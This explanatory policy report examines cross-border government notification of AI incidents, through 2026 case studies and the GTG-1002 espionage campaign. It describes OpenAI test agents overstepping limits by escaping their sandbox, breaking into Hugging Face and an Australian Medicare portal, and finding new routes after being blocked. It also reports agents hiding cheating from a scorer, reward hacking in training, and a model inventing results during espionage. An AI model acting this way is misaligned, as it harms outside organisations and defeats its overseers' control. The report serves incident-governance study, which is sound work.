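# Cross-border notification of AI incidents: one channel for misuse and loss of control

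## Two kinds of AI incident and what a cross-border channel does

Cross-border notification of AI incidents means one government warning another about a serious event involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Suppose security staff at a hospital find an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, moving through the hospital's network and opening patient records. They tell their government. The traffic comes from rented servers in another country, and the model behind the agent seems to come from a company in a third. Nobody can yet tell whether a criminal or a foreign state is directing the agent, or whether it is acting without anyone's direction. The government has hours to decide whom to call abroad and what to tell them.

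In 2025, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, put a larger version of this problem to some fifty officials, former officials and analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players took the roles of the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players wanted an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan if China had launched the attack, a coalition that included China if terrorists had, and immediate work with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI agent had. They thought these responses were mutually exclusive. The exercise shows the risk that a government that guesses wrong may mobilise against the state whose help it needs, although a game with players only in American roles cannot predict how a real crisis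 would go.

### Misuse, accidents, loss of control and near misses

In a misuse event, a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, an extortion gang might instruct an agent to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records for ransom. An accident is unintended harm from an AI system that its operators can still stop or correct. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might misread an instruction and cancel a week of operations before staff switch it off and restore the bookings.

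In a loss-of-control event, an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Suppose a software company sets an agent to test the company's servers. The agent copies itself to machines abroad and keeps probing hospital networks after the company cancels its access.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For instance, the software company's agent might reach the controls of a hospital's oxygen supply, but an engineer might cut the connection before it changes any settings. A failed attack by criminals can also be a near miss, because the term does not depend on how the event began.

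Institutions disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in its policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, uses "AI incident" for events that involve actual harm and "AI hazard" for those that involve only potential harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and lists the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as an unsolved problem in the field. A warning channel will soon have to decide how to treat near misses, because a warning is most useful before the harm occurs.

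Loss of control has no settled definition either, and a broader definition would send more events through the channel. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of the evidence, uses a much narrower definition, which requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it confines emergency planning to catastrophes.

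*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that the European wording could cover a system that behaves unreliably even if its operator easily corrects it, so products already on the market might qualify. The wording in the Safety Report's previous edition would exclude such a system, because it required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

The definition given above falls between reporting only irrecoverable loss of control, which would warn other states too late, and reporting every unreliable product, which would make the serious cases hard to find. It is close to the definition in *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which describes models diverging from authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. Whether an incident meets the definition depends largely on what "promptly" means for the system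 affected. An hour may be prompt for a booking system but far too slow for a hospital's power supply. The definition also does not require the AI system to take control of anything, which fits the argument in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that people can lose control through disruption alone.

A single incident can involve both misuse and loss of control. For example, an extortionist orders an agent to encrypt one clinic's billing files. The agent finds stored passwords, spreads to every hospital in the region, takes down the ambulance dispatch system and keeps going after the extortionist has his money and tells it to stop. This is misuse because he ordered the attack, and it is also loss of control because the agent exceeded his instructions and arresting him would no longer end the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for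 such mixtures by treating loss of control as a range from accidental to intentional and including cases where people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

To an outsider, ordinary misuse can also look like loss of control. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig published details of a ransomware operation it called JADEPUFFER. According to Sysdig's assessment, as summarised by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an AI agent carried out the whole intrusion autonomously once someone had deployed it. A victim who could see only the network traffic would probably have struggled to tell whether anyone was still directing the attack.

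### Easy and hard alignment

How often a channel would carry each kind of event depends partly on how hard alignment is, a technical question that nobody has settled. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Easy alignment is the hypothesis that ordinary training methods will make advanced systems do so reliably, and hard alignment is the hypothesis that they will not. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer.

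These suppositions simplify a range of possibilities, which the online essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* arranges on a scale. At the easy end, even very capable systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions, or do so after diligent training with human feedback. Further up, developers must solve increasingly hard technical problems, and at the top alignment is probably impossible in practice.

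In the essay's easy cases, the main concerns are misuse, unusually reckless developers and institutions that fail at technically simple tasks. A notification channel in that world would mostly carry reports of misuse and accidents, with an occasional report of loss of control because a careless company can skip the methods that work.

If alignment is hard, all of those events continue, and some systems also act outside their authorisation even though competent developers trained them with care. Companies serve the same model to customers in many countries, so a fault that survives training might appear in several states in the same week, with no culprit for the police to look for. Developers might also notice it late. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that models may behave differently in testing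 than in use, and they list deception among the early signs of loss of control already observed.

Misuse persists whether alignment is solved or proves hard. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor for abuse, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make misuse harder to prevent and trace. Even if alignment were solved, a criminal could retrain a downloaded model to do what he intends. If alignment proved hard, more criminals would also lose control of their own agents, like the extortionist whose agent ignores his order to stop.

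Current data do not show which supposition is right. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collects reports of AI systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It logged over 300 in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, according to the OECD incident monitor entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which does not represent the OECD's official views. Eastern Eye (2026) reports a total of more than 1,600 for the year so far. The observatory relies on posts on X, mostly from software developers describing their own work, and thinks it therefore misses many cases. Its category is also far wider than loss of control as defined above, since a developer whose coding agent ignores an instruction can usually close the program. The rise over one month could come from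 worse behaviour, more agents in use or more people posting.

So a channel has to work whether an incident is assumed to be misuse or loss of control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have had both kinds in mind when he proposed a notification process with China. He named both AI agents and malicious actors as sources of cyber threats, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*.

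### Four jobs

Proposals for an "AI hotline" tend to conflate four jobs that differ in how fast a message must arrive and how much it must contain.

| Job | Purpose | Speed | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | Let the other state protect its systems | Hours at most | Little: signs of the intrusion, systems at risk, a number to call back |
| Crisis talk between leaders | Keep a state from mistaking an AI event for an attack | Minutes, if retaliation is possible | Little technical detail, but authority to speak for the state |
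| Request for help | Get the other state to close an account, preserve logs or lend experts | Hours, while the event continues | Exact on a few points, such as the account, server or model version |
| Later learning | Keep the failure from recurring | Weeks or months | A great deal: logs, permissions, design decisions, causes |

An urgent warning does not need to state the cause of an incident. The players in the RAND exercise looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, and Smith and colleagues list several, including hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that an intruder may have compromised. A foreign hospital can disconnect a vulnerable server based on a two-line message.

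Crisis communication involves different people from routine technical reporting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both countries' leaders should be told quickly if an incident touches nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal for a secure line to Beijing, modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Few AI incidents will be that serious. If leaders' offices also had to handle routine technical reports, they would soon stop treating a call on that line as exceptional.

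Requests for help are easy to rank too low. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sorts incidents into three outcomes: "escalate" where states must coordinate, "alert" where sharing information or supporting another state's capacity is enough, and "discard" where no international response is needed. The middle tier suits a state that lacks the specialists to analyse an incident and can wait for help. But a request for help shutting off an agent that is still active in a hospital's systems is as urgent as any warning.

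Learning from incidents depends on evidence that takes time to gather. Sidhu and colleagues want investigators to have records of how users and agents acted, how an agent's permissions changed, and who approved which safeguards. Most near misses should be reported for this purpose, although one that exposes a flaw in a widely used model may justify a warning the same day. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely collect their own. If governments use one form for all four jobs, officials will be tempted to hold back the warning until they can fill in the box for the cause.

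### From the developer to a foreign government

The source state is where a developer built the AI system or where someone is running it. The affected state is where the incident causes or may cause harm. There can be two source states, as in the hospital case, where the model came from one country and the servers were in another. According to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), Bessent has described the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 as a way for each country to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That wording suggests that the developer's state should give notice, but it is less clear what a government must do when criminals on its territory run a model developed in another country.

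A warning normally starts with the developer, which notices the event and tells an agency of its own government. The agency judges whether the event meets the notification threshold, the agreed condition under which a state must warn another. The national contact point, an office that sends and receives notifications at any hour, then informs its counterpart abroad, which alerts the hospitals or network operators at risk. Each step adds delay. To speed up reporting from company to government, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named contacts on both sides and emergency phone lines staffed around the clock. The proposal is modeled on US nuclear regulation, which requires a plant to notify the regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and to keep reporting as the event unfolds.

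For AI that link is weak. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that leading AI companies in the United States and China do not currently give their governments the information a channel would need. Some states have borrowed reporting duties from other fields, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a duty written for data breaches or service outages may never apply to an AI incident that involves neither, however severe it is. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would first need domestic reporting rules and then have to agree on a threshold. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

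In the hospital case, notification goes in the opposite direction. The affected state learns of the event first, and the developer may know nothing because the harm occurs outside its own systems, a blind spot that Gomez and colleagues also describe. The affected state must work out whose model and whose servers are involved, call the right government's contact point and ask that government to reach the company. If it cannot identify the model, it may not know which government to call.

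A single channel for misuse and loss of control would suit the first hours of an incident, when the sender often cannot tell which kind of event it is facing. Separate channels would force it to guess, whereas a single channel could use a cause-neutral threshold, based only on actual or possible effects. The argument against a single channel is that the two kinds of event require different things from the two governments. When an AI system has escaped its operators, both governments usually gain from containing it, and the main obstacle is a developer's reluctance to reveal its technology and its mistakes. When someone has misused a system, the receiving government may be sheltering the attacker or may be the attacker, and a frank message could reveal how much the victim knows. A government might also describe its own attack as a loss of control. A single channel would therefore need rules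 that let a state send an early warning without trusting the state that receives it.

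## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing broke into several outside systems. These included a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and systems at Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide. Nobody had told the agents to enter either organisation's systems. These two break-ins show where a warning can be delayed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but could not tell whose agents were responsible. Australia did not detect its breach and learned of it from an email twelve weeks later.

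### Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most a model can do. The test environment is supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the break-in to 11–13 July. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's own timeline, the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

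Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. By then it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had also notified law enforcement, which was reasonable because criminals might have been behind the intrusion.

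The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring flagged odd activity in its research network, but staff did not connect it with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the source within a day of comparing it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

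OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged activity inside the research network, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline and blocked the routes they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again. These were near misses. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

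OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The counts are approximate because METR lacked data on a small part of the activity and relied on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text.

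Six weeks after the attack, OpenAI and METR still disagreed about the agents' motive, although their investigators could read the agents' step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. A government that waited to learn the motive before warning others would have waited at least six weeks.

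### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach began when OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had difficulty getting the figures, it went beyond what the portal makes public. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model reached internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records. It also found that its models had entered systems at three other Australian public bodies.

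This happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI discovered it only because the Hugging Face breach led the company to review its past training and testing. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company told nobody in the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.

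Staff at the agency checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They took until 15 September to confirm that the flaw OpenAI described was real. The agency notified the Australian Cyber Security Centre that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator found out nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it.

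The email was late and wrong on one point. After spending four weeks on the incident, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. However, the company's account of 29 September listed credentials among the things the model had reached.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he told the inquiry staff chose the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.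 He had changed his mind about waiting, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

### Where the time went

A warning about a break-in can be delayed at three stages: detecting the activity, attributing it to a particular system and operator, and telling the victim. The two incidents were delayed at different stages.

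| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim detected it | Within 2 days | Never |
| OpenAI detected its agents' activity | After 8 days | After up to 55 days |
| OpenAI linked the activity to the victim | 1 day later | In the same review |
| OpenAI told the victim | The same day | At least 29 days later |
| Total, from break-in to notice | 9 days | 84 days |

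The 84 days run from the US date of the break-in. Counted in Australian dates, the delay was 83 days.

Hugging Face had detected the intruder by 13 July but could not identify who was behind it. OpenAI, a customer, could identify the agents but did not know it should look. If the US government had asked every large AI developer that week to check whether its agents had been active on Hugging Face, OpenAI might have identified them several days sooner. A channel between governments could also carry this kind of request when the victim and the developer are in different countries.

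In the Medicare case, the avoidable delay came after OpenAI knew, but even a perfect notification channel would have removed only about a third of the 84 days, because for up to 55 of them nobody had anything to report. Reducing the rest requires better monitoring by developers and by the owners of government websites. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company already knew the outcome of that case, so the test may overstate how well the system works. A better sign is that, as Kwon told the inquiry, OpenAI reported a further breach of a New South Wales government system to the state within 48 hours.

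Faster detection will also produce more notices. By the October hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and its review was still under way. A notification threshold would have to exclude most of these incidents.

Private warning and public disclosure also need separate timetables. On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases of misaligned behaviour, together with six reports. Tom's Hardware points out that the reports did not include the Medicare breach and that the framework puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. There are good reasons to keep a flaw out of the news until its owner has fixed it, but they do not justify a delay in telling the owner.

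### What governments could have told each other

Both companies in the Hugging Face case are American, so the United States was the source state and an affected state. Other countries had a stake because their companies and researchers use the platform. In the Medicare case, the United States was the source state and Australia was the affected state. The table shows what a government could truthfully have said as the facts came in, assuming companies and agencies had told it what they knew.

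| Date | What was known | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Nobody knew of the Medicare breach | None |
| 5 July | OpenAI knew its agents had taken over an internal server | United States to others: no urgent warning, but a near miss to share later |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face knew an AI agent had broken in, but not whose | United States to others: "An AI agent of unknown origin has entered a platform your companies use. Replace credentials stored there." |
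| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face had matched their evidence | United States to others: "The agents came from a US company's test. We have no sign that a person directed the attack. The company is stopping the tests." |
| 12 August | OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach | United States to Australia: "A US company's model read non-public files on this portal in June. Keep your logs and check for changes." |
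| 15 September | The Australian Cyber Security Centre knew | Australia to United States: "Ask the company to preserve its records and search for other Australian sites." |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR had published their findings | United States to others: lessons for developers and network owners |

The message of 13–16 July named no culprit, but any company with credentials on the platform could have acted on it. Governments that had begun to suspect a criminal gang or a foreign state would have learned from the message of 20 July that they could stop looking for one.

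A rival government might not have believed that no person had directed the attack. For the five weeks until METR's findings appeared, the public evidence for this came from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account carried some weight because it was the victim and had little reason to protect OpenAI. Its chief executive said on 21 July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own systems. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese ministry, or a Chinese company's agents attacked an American one, the targeted government would need stronger proof, and would probably need it sooner.

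Australia's experience shows that a warning can stall after it arrives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre was probably the office best placed to contact foreign counterparts on 10 September, but it didn't hear about the warning until five days later. OpenAI had sent the warning to the wrong address, but Services Australia then treated it as a report of a software flaw to verify. The agency could have marked the warning as unconfirmed and passed it on before checking the flaw.

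### Accident or loss of control?

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the breaches there were accidental. The software developer Simon Willison files the Hugging Face case under "accidental cyberattacks" on his weblog (Willison, 2026). Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously while it explored what it could do (Fortune, 2026).

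The case for this reading rests largely on how OpenAI set up the test. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and at least some of those 198 seem to be impossible. They make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI therefore describes the incident as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In a new test after the incident, it also found that models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. If that result holds up, most of the danger came from testing conditions that customers never encounter.

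Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of these tests took place at least three months before the disclosure. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Faulty tests may explain many of these incidents, but the problem is hard to attribute to one laboratory's bad luck when it occurs at several competent companies.

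The evidence for loss of control is how the agents behaved after the test went wrong. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, although OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. On 6 July, OpenAI's staff thought they had closed the agents' routes to the internet, but the agents found another within two days.

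OpenAI's own review of the models' training supports this. In some training tasks, agents succeeded by using parts of the system that OpenAI had not meant them to touch, and the training process rewarded them for it. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. OpenAI established this only after the attack. A faulty test may have given the agents the opportunity, but training had already made them more inclined to take it.

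The hacking test alone cannot explain these incidents. The agent in the Medicare breach was looking up health spending, so it was not acting on an instruction to find software flaws. It did lack the usual safeguards, and like the ExploitGym agents it had run into an obstacle.

Much of the disagreement is about words. People who call these events accidents usually mean that nobody intended the harm, which nobody seriously disputes. Whether the operators had lost control depends on whether they could promptly stop the agents, so an unintended error such as a badly configured test can still lead to loss of control.

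The Hugging Face breach was a temporary loss of control by the definition used here. OpenAI had the means to stop the agents and began using them on 20 July, but by then the agents had spent three days in another company's systems and the break-in was a week old. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The breach would not meet the much narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control without prohibitive difficulty or loss.

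The Medicare case is less clearly a loss of control. Nobody was watching that agent, so there is no sign that anyone tried to stop it and failed. The case counts as loss of control only if operators who do not notice an agent's actions are treated as unable to stop them. A warning channel should treat them that way, because the portal's owner is equally exposed whether the operators failed to stop the agent or failed to notice it.

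Together, the two incidents are evidence that today's training does not yet keep capable models within their instructions when a task is blocked. They are weaker evidence on whether ordinary methods could do so with better tasks and rewards, and they do not settle how hard alignment is. OpenAI's remedies are ordinary methods. It plans to penalise unauthorised access during training and to catch more of the cases in which a model earns a reward by breaking the rules. The New South Wales breach happened after the company had begun adding precautions, and so far it shows more improvement in detection than in behaviour. If models trained with these changes still enter systems without permission, the hypothesis that alignment is hard will become considerably more plausible.

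## The AI-run espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In a 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and an AI agent did most of the breaking in, whereas the agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 did so without being told to. Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. State-sponsored misuse is the hardest kind for a channel between governments to handle, because the government that receives the warning may have ordered the attack.

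### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and published its findings on 13 November, about two months after the detection.

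Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The operators approved each shift from scouting a network to breaking into it and decided which data to take, so the campaign was misuse rather than loss of control. The model sometimes invented results and claimed to have passwords that did not work, but Anthropic describes no point at which the operators could not stop it.

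The percentage also measures effort, not difficulty. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed the agent, which people did. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

Anthropic says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", along with industry partners and the relevant authorities. It did not name the authorities or the victims. If it told only the US government, the other governments whose agencies were targets would have depended on Washington to pass on the warning.

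### China's denial and the researchers' doubts

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details but called the accusation groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). He added that China opposes hacking and rejects smears made in the name of cybersecurity. His colleague Guo Jiakun had answered a different hacking accusation in much the same words ten weeks earlier (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025). China would probably have issued the denial whether or not Anthropic was right, so it is weak evidence either way.

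The US government handles Chinese accusations similarly. In October 2025 a Chinese ministry accused the United States of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. Fortune (2025) reports that the ministry claimed to have evidence but did not include it in its post, and that the US embassy replied by talking about Chinese hacking.

Outside researchers complained, with more reason, that they could not check Anthropic's work. Security reports normally include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Anthropic's report included none. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont told his followers that it contained nothing defenders could act on. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, points out that without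 indicators, other organisations cannot tell whether the same group attacked them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had really speeded up and how often people had to step in.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That answers part of the complaint, but a ministry or chemical company abroad without such an agreement would still have had no indicators to search for.

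Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has commercial interests in how people see AI risk, but LeCun's accusation is not evidence that the intrusions did not happen. Most of the criticism concerned how much AI had contributed to the campaign and the limited information Anthropic had published.

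### From an account to a government

Technical evidence can lead investigators to an account, a server or working habits, but it rarely shows who gave the order. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers', and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China.

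The working hours would fit a private contractor as well as a ministry, and an impostor could copy them. The overlap with earlier hackers is stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it without the details. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. The odd choice of model could also be a reason to doubt the attribution. Even if Anthropic is right that the state sponsored the group, its evidence does not show whether China's leaders ordered this campaign or knew about it.

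A later case shows how a similar profile can mislead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, China, who scouted foreign government networks and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but found that the operators aimed their hands-on intrusions only at victims in China. It also reports that they took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. If the US government had assumed that the group worked for the Chinese government, it might not have warned China that the group was breaking into Chinese companies.

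Even when investigators know which account was used, they can identify the wrong person. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign with stolen access keys, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. The company also no longer treats skill as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what once took a state's resources.

If Washington had told Beijing about GTG-1002 in September 2025, while Anthropic was still tracing accounts, the operators could have switched accounts and erased their traces, assuming the attribution was right. A notice detailed enough to be convincing would also have shown them which habits had given them away. A notice that blames a government is an accusation even when sent privately, so officials would probably have denied it instead of investigating. Leaving out the evidence would reduce these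 risks but give an innocent government little to investigate.

Telling the suspected government could still be useful. If the attribution is wrong, that government may help find the real culprit. If it is right, learning that others have noticed might make the government more cautious. But these benefits do not depend on speed. A diplomat can deliver the message after the victims have secured their systems, while a duty to warn within hours would force officials to send it before then.

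### Criminals and terrorists

Both governments usually have a reason to help when the attackers work for neither of them. Anthropic's 2026 report describes several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The groups used Claude to speed up their break-ins. At one technology provider, they took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. After breaching one software company, an affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

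A government that hears about such a theft can warn its own companies, close accounts and preserve evidence without admitting anything about itself. In one such theft, the criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A warning could not have saved that victim, but it could have reached some of its customers before the thieves took their data.

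Terrorists threaten governments in a similar way, although states disagree about who counts as a terrorist. Some governments also protect criminals who are useful to them, or call dissidents criminals. The first request through the channel should therefore be to stop an attack or preserve records of it. Requests for a suspect's name should go through police and courts, which can ask for proof.

### Suspected biological misuse

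If a developer suspects that someone is using its model to make a pathogen more dangerous, both the police and public-health authorities need a warning. Anthropic's 2026 report covers biological misuse, and news organisations described its cases differently. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that scientific researchers used the models to develop such weapons. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WDBO, more cautiously describes blocked research that "could have led to biological weapons". Reports sent through a channel would carry the same uncertainty, because the same research may be useful for medicine or for a weapon, and the developer can see the user's questions but not what happens in the laboratory.

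The police need to know who the user is and where. Health authorities need to know which pathogen is involved and roughly where, so that laboratories can test unusual cases and hospitals can check their supplies of treatments. Health authorities do not need the user's name, and leaving it out would protect a scientist whose work turns out to be legitimate.

If the user works for a government laboratory, asking that government's police for help raises the same problem as in the GTG-1002 case. The health warning is easier to send because an escaped pathogen would threaten that country's population too. The warning should go to more than one government, since an outbreak could reach countries outside a bilateral channel.

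### When a warning becomes an accusation

In mid-October 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops, spoiling food worth millions of euros, and also attacked a blood bank. On 9 November France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). France summoned the Iranian ambassador, and Iran rejected the accusation the next day, according to Xinhua's *Iran rejects France's accusation of involvement in cyberattack* (2026).

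On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about the planned dialogue with China, which includes the incident channel agreed in September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. Two days later he told the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, that the Iranians had used a Chinese model in the French attacks. He said Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*.

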